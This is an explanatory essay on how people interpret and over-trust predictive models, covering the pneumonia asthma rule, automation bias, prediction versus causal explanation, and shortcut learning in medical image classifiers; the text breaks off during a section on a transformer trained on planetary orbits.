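# How people interpret and over-trust predictive models learned from data

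## What a predictive model is, and what trusting one means

A predictive model is a function fitted to past data that outputs a prediction for a new case. Examples include hospital risk scores, image classifiers, which label photographs or X-rays, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before it. No person writes down the rule that turns input into output in these models. Instead, a procedure adjusts the function until its outputs match recorded answers. A causal model, by contrast, describes what causes what, and it implies how outcomes would change if someone altered something. People who have a predictive model that works often want it to provide this causal information too, and often believe that it does. Research on how people interpret predictive models examines when that belief is justified, and how people come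 to hold it when it is not.

### Fitting and testing

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Hospital care is expensive, and people with mild cases are more comfortable at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a predictive model, using the records of 14,199 adult patients from 78 American hospitals. Each record included 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood chemistry and whether the patient had asthma, and recorded whether the patient died in hospital.

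One of the eight was a small neural network, a function that passes its inputs through simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, of which this one had about 600. For each training patient, the network took in the patient's findings and put out a number. The fitting procedure compared that number with the patient's outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival, and changed the weights slightly to shrink the gap. The researchers went through the training patients 20,000 times, which took a workstation of the period about a day.

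A function with enough weights can match its training cases by nearly memorising them, which doesn't help it predict outcomes for new patients. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes such overfitting as reliance on patterns that are in the training data only by chance. The standard safeguard is to test the model on cases held back from training. Cooper's group set aside 4,352 patients at random, fitted the models on the other 9,847, and then tested them on the patients set aside. About 11% of those test patients died. Among the roughly 30% whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

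Even a careful test score is an estimate, and it can make a model look better than it is. The researchers used all 14,199 records, including those of the test patients, to help choose the variables for one model, a logistic regression (a standard formula that adds up weighted findings). They warned that this could bias its result. When they refitted the neural network on ten new random splits, it did a little worse than on the original split, which they attributed to chance in how the original split was drawn.

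A held-out test cannot show whether a model predicts well for a good reason or a bad one. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, in the same months, under the same doctors. Any pattern in how those hospitals worked therefore appears in both sets, and a model that exploits it scores better. The eight models also had error rates within one percentage point of each other, though they used quite different evidence. The neural network used all 46 findings, another model used nine, and two did not use the chest X-ray. They often made errors on different patients, too. Nobody could have worked out from their scores which findings mattered, or why.

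### The asthma rule

Another of the eight methods produced a list of if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give examples in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*: a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is high risk. A doctor can check rules like these at a glance. One rule from the project looked absurd, because under it pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

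*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case; Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. The pattern was real. Asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. None of the 46 findings recorded the treatment patients later received, so a model fitted to them could only link asthma with fewer deaths. If a hospital used the model's predictions to decide whom to send home, an asthma patient could get a low risk score and be sent home without the intensive care that had made such patients less likely to die.

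The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one of its two datasets, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The team still judged the networks too dangerous to use. It could have dealt with the asthma pattern, for instance by deleting that variable or refitting without those patients, but it worried about similar patterns that no rule had exposed. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too, though this was an inference because nobody could look inside the network. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as safe to send home. The project went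 forward with logistic regression, which had the same flaw, but a doctor could see it and correct it by changing one weight. Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted the same patients' data with an additive model, which gives each finding its own readable curve. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed.

Lasko and colleagues think the usual account of this case misplaces the fault. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it, which is a causal question. The original researchers were aware of the gap. Their records covered only inpatients, and both Ambrosino's paper and Cooper's state the assumption that a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Cooper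 and colleagues explained that ideal data would probably never exist, because a trial that sent pneumonia patients home at random would be unethical. The assumption failed for patients with asthma. Correcting the asthma weight by hand, as the 2015 paper proposes, fixes one such failure but still relies on the assumption elsewhere.

That diagnosis seems right, and Caruana has since taken a position close to it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment, where it would be dangerous despite having the same test score. Still, as Lasko and colleagues acknowledge, people noticed that the assumption had failed only because they could read the model's rule. The project's second dataset changed the outcome to be predicted. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with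 community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied 2,287 patients, some of whom had never entered a hospital ward, and counted intensive care for respiratory failure or shock as a bad outcome alongside death. An asthma patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care was therefore no longer recorded as a success.

Understanding how a model gets from input to output is different from using it to understand why something in the world happens. The asthma rule was as easy to understand as a model can be, since it went directly from "asthma" to "lower risk". A reader with no clinical background could have understood it perfectly and still concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The rule prompted someone to ask why these patients survived, but the explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues write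 that their own readable model "is not causal", and leave the underlying reasons for human experts to infer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust in a predictive model is the belief that its predictions are reliable enough, and well enough founded, to act on. Over-trust is believing that a model is more reliable or better founded than it is. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe it as miscalibrated trust. A model or a person is well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. A risk model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk of death die. A user is well calibrated if the model is right about as often as the user expects. But a doctor could know the pneumonia model's exact test score and still over-trust it by assuming that the score held for patients whom the hospital sent home.

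Over-reliance is the behaviour of following a wrong prediction. Researchers measure it as the share of wrong predictions that a user follows. Under-reliance is rejecting a right prediction, measured as the share of right predictions that the user rejects. If a system gives 100 yes-or-no predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user follows 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, the user's over-reliance is 60% (12 of 20) and under-reliance is 5% (4 of 80).

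| | System right (80) | System wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the prediction | 76 | 12 |
| User rejects the prediction | 4 | 8 |
| User's final answer is right | 76 | 8 |

Over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so the user is right 76 + 8 = 84 times, compared with 80 for the system. The over-reliance rate is high, but it covers only the 20 cases where the system is wrong.

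In general, if the system is right a share *a* of the time, and the user's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are *o* and *u*, the user is right a share *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) of the time. The user beats the system whenever they reject more wrong predictions than right ones (in this example, 8 against 4). The same two rates can therefore improve on one system and do worse than another. If this user had a system that was right 95 times in 100, and the rates stayed at 60% and 5%, the user would be right about 92 times in 100, which is worse than if they had accepted every prediction.

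Whether the system is useful to this person also depends on how well they would do alone. Someone who would get 70 right alone gets 14 more right with the system, despite over-relying on it, while someone who would get 90 right alone gets six fewer.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equal, though in medicine some do more harm than others. The doctors on the pneumonia project wanted a "low risk" label to be correct about 99% of the time. In Ambrosino and colleagues' tests, a rule list that met this standard classified only about 45% of patients correctly overall, because it wrongly labelled so many "high risk". A list that weighted all errors equally classified about 90% correctly, but roughly one in ten of the patients it labelled low risk had died. So the harm done by the 12 wrong predictions that a user follows depends on which mistakes they are.

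In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka found heavy over-reliance on a useful computer aid in a laboratory experiment. Eighty students did a simplified flying task with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an aid that announced the events, but it missed six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were fully reliable. Those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Yet they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, against 83.68 for the students without it. They got about eleven more events right than the unaided students among the 88 where the aid worked, and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed.

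On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Their average estimate would not have predicted this. However, students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it took responsibility off them, followed more of the wrong instructions (the correlations were 0.59 and 0.66).

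Research of this kind produced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in cockpits and control rooms. In a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those who had a traditional checklist. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) used the term for errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information themselves. They may act on a wrong prompt, or miss a problem because no prompt came. Skitka later asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. With both in plain view, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. This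 suggests that people in the flying task had mostly failed to look at their gauges, rather than looked at them and sided with the computer anyway. More recent writers use the term loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, applies it to any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The older, narrower sense is more useful because it applies only when people could have checked the output. A user who had no means of checking the 12 wrong predictions in the example over-relied on the system but did not show automation bias in this sense.

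## Arguments over whether a fitted model can explain the world

The pneumonia models predicted deaths well, but the explanation for why asthma patients survived came from people who knew the hospitals. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how general this gap between prediction and explanation is. Some think a model fitted to data can never provide an explanation by itself. Others think it can under the right conditions, or can at least help people find one.

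### Two purposes for a model

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a particular random process produced the data, such as one in which each extra year of age multiplies a patient's odds of dying by a fixed amount, and use the data to estimate the numbers in that process. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman complained that statisticians had committed themselves almost exclusively to the first approach, which had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. If the assumed process is wrong, a careful estimate of its numbers may reveal little about the world. Breiman thought the second approach could be more informative as well as more accurate.

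*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory from predictive modelling by purpose rather than method. According to the summary in the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), researchers who want to explain start from a theory, turn its claims into statistical hypotheses, fit a model to test them, and translate the result back into a claim about the subject. Researchers who want to predict can use any method that produces predictions for new cases. Two people could therefore fit the same formula to the same records for different purposes. The one who wants to explain also needs reasons to interpret the fitted coefficients as effects, and a good fit does not provide them.

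### Seeing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. At the first level, the question is how often Y is true among cases where we see that X is true, which Pearl writes as P(y | x). At the second, it is how often Y would be true if someone intervened to make X true, which he writes as P(y | do(x)). At the third, it is whether Y would have been true without X in a particular case where both were true.

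A model can predict an outcome without showing how to change it. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. A model could use time spent to predict grades, but a struggling student who worked less would not do better, because aptitude affects both the time and the grade. An unobserved factor like this is called a confounder.

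Observational data alone cannot settle what would happen if people intervened. Suppose that X is 1 half the time, and that Y is 1 in 80% of cases when X is 1 and in 20% of cases when X is 0. These figures could come from a world in which X causes Y, or from one in which a hidden factor determines X and separately influences Y, while X has no effect.

| | X causes Y | A hidden factor drives both |
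|---|---|---|
| Y is 1 among cases where X happens to be 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Y is 1 among cases where X happens to be 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Y is 1 after someone sets X to 0 | 20% | 50% |

In the second world, setting X to 1 doesn't change the hidden factor, which is still 1 half the time, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Both worlds produce identical records, so a model fitted to either would make the same predictions and get the same score on held-out cases. More records wouldn't help. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, by which even complete knowledge of what can be observed is almost always insufficient to answer every question about the effects of interventions. Choosing between the two worlds requires an experiment,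 a situation that resembles one, or knowledge from outside the data.

Experiments in turn leave questions at the third level open. If 80% of patients recover with a drug and 20% recover without it, the drug may cure 60% of patients, while another 20% would recover anyway and the last 20% would not recover either way. Or it may cure 80% and prevent recovery in the other 20%, who would have recovered without it. A trial would give the same result in both cases, but among treated patients, the drug caused three-quarters of the recoveries in the first case and all of them in the second.

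The difference between the first two levels became a problem for the pneumonia project when its doctors wanted to use predictions about hospital patients to decide whom to send home.

### Many models that fit equally well

Data are often not enough to identify a single model, even when causes are not in question. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, defines it as the existence of many different but equally good models. Breiman used it to argue against the first culture, because people who assume a process generated the data cannot tell which of these models describes that process.

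Suppose that fast breathing and low blood oxygen nearly always occur together in a hospital's records. A model could put all its weight on breathing, put it all on oxygen, or split it between them, and predict about equally well in each case. A doctor who saw only the model based on breathing might conclude that blood oxygen does not matter. Correlated measurements like these probably explain why the pneumonia project's eight models had similar error rates but relied on quite different evidence.

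More data can narrow the choice here, because a large enough sample will include patients who have only one of the two signs, but it cannot help in the two-world example, where the rival accounts predict the same observations. In practice, researchers can face both problems at once, when several functions fit the records and each function is compatible with several causal explanations.

Choosing the model that predicts best does not reliably identify the process that produced the data. In a 2020 study reported by Nautilus, the neuroscientists Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to synthetic data from a process they had built themselves. Some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from that process and had features it lacked. With recordings from a real brain, the researchers could have ranked the models by their predictions but could not have compared them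 with the true process.

### What a capable agent must have learned

However, results for systems that do more than predict well on familiar cases suggest that a fitted model can capture causes. Richens and Everitt consider an agent, meaning anything that makes a choice based on what it observes and receives a score for the result. A classifier counts, since it chooses a label. Suppose someone changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is, but gives it no chance to retrain. If the agent still chooses as well as possible after every change in a large set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its score.

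The two worlds in the table show how an observer can get this information from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent bets on whether Y will be 1 when someone sets X to 1 and then, with probability *r*, also forces Y to be 0. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.8(1 − *r*), so the agent should bet on 1 until *r* reaches 0.375, where this probability falls to one half. If a hidden factor drives both, the probability is 0.5(1 − *r*), and the agent should bet on 0 as soon as *r* is above zero. An observer who sees only the bets can find the value of *r* at which they switch and work out what setting X does to Y. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover the whole network of causes.

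If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out good choices for every such change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

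The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, including ones it never observes. Its choice must not affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this condition. The best choice must depend on how the environment behaves, because if one choice were always best, the agent could make it without learning anything about the environment. The theorem also has finely tuned exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of the scores but not their average.

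A successor, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drops the changes to the environment and considers agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment must have finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules must stay fixed. The proof gives the agent either-or goals whose two halves conflict. For example, the agent might have to commit itself either to an action producing a certain result at most *k* times in *n* tries, or to its producing the result more often than that. The agent's choices as *k* varies show how likely the result is. If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its success rate on each goal falls short of the best possible rate by at most a fraction *δ*, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

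√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

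Handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If two features of a state always appear together, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which causes the other. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average over the test goals. If we also assume that the agent's actions count as interventions, the recovered model can be used to predict what an action would cause. But even a perfect agent's choices don't generally determine what would have happened if it had acted differently, just as a drug trial doesn't generally show how a particular patient would have done on the other treatment.

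Neither theorem covers a model trained only to predict. The 2024 result would apply to a classifier that stayed accurate after every relevant change, but a held-out test measures accuracy when nothing has changed. Sending asthma patients home would have been such a change, and the pneumonia network's predictions for them would probably have failed. The 2025 result requires a system that acts over several steps, and a risk score does not act. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about how the environment works. Wanting robustness is also not enough to achieve it because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

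A language model trained further to carry out long tasks may come closer to meeting these conditions. Researchers would have to test this with varied goals or in changed environments, because a model can predict text well without meeting them. Even where the theorems apply, the causal model is implicit in the pattern of the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt hope that people will extract readable causal models from systems that control things nobody fully understands, such as the hot plasma in a fusion experiment. Until someone does, the users of such a system may understand no more than they did before.

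### Does it matter that nobody can read the model?

Philosophers have asked whether a person must understand a model before using it to understand the world. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the obstacle is usually link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting what the model relies on with what operates in the world. People often blame opacity instead, which is the difficulty of seeing how the model gets from input to output.

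The argument begins with a program that computes factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for 7. There are at least two ways to do this. The program can keep a running product, or it can multiply the number by the factorial of the next number down, which it computes the same way. The method is hidden from a scientist whose climate model includes factorials, but the scientist does not need to know it because it would explain nothing more about the climate.

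In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling published a model to study racial segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin has to move just because it is in a local minority. The lesson doesn't depend on whether someone runs the model on a computer or by hand, or on the order in which the coins move.

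Schelling's model is completely transparent, but when it appeared it showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, not why any real city was segregated. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Studies two decades later provided limited evidence that such preferences influence where people move. If they had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any actual city, however well people understood its rules.

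Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, called Deep Patient, used the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the tests did not distinguish people who would develop it from those who would not. This suggests the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

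The third network predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of a gay person and five of a straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also picked up grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. In Sullivan's view, the three networks differ in how much they help people understand because the outside evidence for each one differs.

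Sullivan accepts that people can understand little with a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. But Sullivan thinks developers know enough about a network to understand things with it, because they know how they trained it and can check indirectly what it uses. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart disagree, starting with the comparison to factorials. The factorial rule fits in one line and gives the right output for every input. Nobody can state such a rule for a deep network, which has many layers of units. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and people have labelled some tens of thousands. So nobody has a short rule that gives the correct digit for every image, and the function the network computes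 is too complicated for a person to reason with. Schelling, by contrast, wrote his model's rules himself, and they correspond to a simple story about why people move.

Räz and Beisbart also argue that nobody fully understands why deep networks predict well on new cases. In one experiment they discuss, researchers randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, and networks still learned to match the images with the meaningless labels. Such networks can therefore memorise, yet when the labels are correct they find patterns that carry over to new images, and existing theory only partly explains why. Someone who does not know why a network succeeds cannot rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons. On this view, that person lacks explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a correct explanation of why a thing happens, but may still gain a weaker kind of understanding,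 such as a sense of which things in a field go together.

Their strongest point is that opacity and link uncertainty are hard to separate. People can't gather evidence that what a model relies on matches the world unless they know what it relies on. The asthma rule supports this point, since doctors caught the problem only by reading the rule. It also supports Sullivan, since reading the rule was not enough to interpret it correctly. Reading a model and checking it against the world both seem necessary, at least when nobody can say in advance which features might mislead.

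Sullivan's later work moves partway towards this. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, argues that the central question is which aspects of a model people need to know to reduce link uncertainty in a given case. The importance the model gives to each feature is likely to be one of them. The paper concludes that most machine-learning models give only how-possibly explanations, and that further research has to show whether the possible causes are real.

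Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares neural networks with toy models like Schelling's, which can be useful even though they leave out most of reality. A viewer can learn as much about a face from a photograph with inverted colours as from the original, if they know how to convert it back. In the same way, a network that works very differently from its subject can support true conclusions if people know how to translate facts about the network into facts about the world. Sullivan concedes that they may not know the translation, and that opacity may then start to matter. The two sides now agree that few deep networks explain anything without further work, but they differ over how much of that work involves looking inside the network.

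### Illusions of understanding and epicycles

A how-possibly explanation does little harm if scientists recognise it as one, but Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, fear that scientists often will not. They describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. A scientist who fits a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy has this illusion if they conclude that they know how the phenomenon works. Messeri and Crockett connect it with the "prediction–explanation fallacy", which is uncritically treating a model built for prediction as an explanation.

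The other two illusions concern research communities. Scientists under an illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit their tools. Scientists under an illusion of objectivity believe a system has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

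Their evidence for the first illusion comes partly from experiments in which people mistook other people's knowledge for their own. Participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who looked up explanations online, and students who answered test questions with an AI system's help, also overestimated what they knew. The participants were not scientists who build and test models for a living, so the experiments make the danger plausible but don't show how common it is. Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all use of AI in science. They note that the tension between prediction and explanation predates AI, and that the risk may be low when researchers use a tool for work within their own expertise.

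In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, Zador (2026) draws a comparison with ancient astronomy. Ptolemy and his followers placed the Earth at the centre and built each planet's path from circles moving on other circles. For a thousand years, their tables predicted where planets would appear. When Newton's account replaced theirs, Zador writes, accuracy barely improved, but a single law now covered the planets, falling apples and the tides. Zador calls this compression. A good theory, in this view, is short enough for a person to hold in mind and use to work out what happens next. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the electrical pulse of a nerve cell have only four variables, and they both predict the pulse's shape and show how it arises. AlphaFold predicts the folded shapes of proteins but gives a person nothing comparable to reason with.

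Zador takes seriously the argument that the public pays for cures and would be content with predictions that led to them, but answers that understanding carries over to new problems. The essay cites an experiment in which a neural network accurately predicted simulated orbits without learning a consistent law of gravity. Such a network could predict where points of light will appear in the sky, but nobody could use it to send a rocket to the Moon.

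Getting to the Moon also requires prediction, though under conditions unlike those in the records. If Ptolemy's tables and Newton's law predicted the familiar sky about equally well, their accuracy there could not show which was closer to the truth, as the Rashomon effect would lead one to expect. They differed in how well they predicted under other conditions. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against testing a model only on more of the same data than against prediction in general. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which success after enough changes in conditions requires a causal model.

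Prediction may also help researchers develop theory. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that neural networks are hard to understand, but deny that neuroscientists who use them face a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. A good predictor can reveal that there is something to explain. If a network predicts schizophrenia from ordinary medical records better than existing methods, the records contain information that those methods miss, and researchers can look for it. *Loss Data Analytics* notes that many scientific fields rarely use predictive models to develop theory, but some researchers have made discoveries this way.

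This answers Messeri and Crockett's first worry only when the researchers go on to investigate the patterns the network highlights. It does less to answer their second, because a network can only highlight patterns in the data it receives. For example, no model fitted to the pneumonia records could have pointed to intensive care, because the records did not include it.

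## Tests of whether accurate models have learned the underlying mechanism

Testing the model on more held-out patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the asthma problem. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change something, such as by erasing part of an image, testing the model at another hospital, or training it further on a task that requires knowledge of the mechanism. Many accurate models have done badly on such tests, although recent experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on how the model is built.

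### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. Researchers often call reliance on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions and failed when he could not see the questioner's face.

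Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older kind of model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers then computed heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags distinguished the horse pictures from the others.

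The researchers confirmed this by editing the images. Removing the tag made the older classifier much less confident in the label "horse" but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The network also used a shortcut. Lapuschkin's team found none when they inspected its heatmaps by hand for all 20 kinds of object in the collection. They then used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups, and one group showed that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the image borders. Software had padded the borders to make the pictures square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue.

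In medicine, a model can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both sites combined, but only 0.805 on one site alone and 0.733 on the other. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

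The combined score was high because ranking a patient with pneumonia above one without it usually meant ranking a Mount Sinai patient above an NIH patient. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

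To test whether the pneumonia networks used this difference, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the rates at the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the networks scored higher on new cases from the same hospitals and lower on cases from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last two rows is too large to be due to chance.

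DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found an extreme version of this problem in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. To build such networks quickly, developers had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size.

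Testing a model at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. In both of the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues compared, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays, so a network that relied on positioning could score well on either dataset. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detected the tube could do well at hospitals everywhere, yet miss newly arrived patients who had no tube. As with asthma, the records would reflect treatment that patients had not yet received when the model was used.

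Later audits have looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used separate networks to test whether individual image properties, such as sharpness, separated positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast did in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. An audit like this can only rule out the shortcuts it tests for. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found no clinically viable models, and warned that adding more data does not necessarily help. It offers software that screens large X-ray collections and flags images for a person to inspect.

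### A model that predicts orbits

A model could avoid shortcuts of this kind and still not have learned the mechanism. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary motion, where the mechanism is known. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well, and Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses. The law gives the force between two bodies as

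*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the outcome. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

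Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further on a small new dataset) to predict forces instead of positions. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied 1% of the true forces. Because they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, the model didn't need to know the masses. It only had to work out the direction of the sun and how the force changed with distance, but it predicted the forces poorly. A very simple comparison model, which had access to the true state of each system and copied from the two most similar labelled cases, predicted them well.

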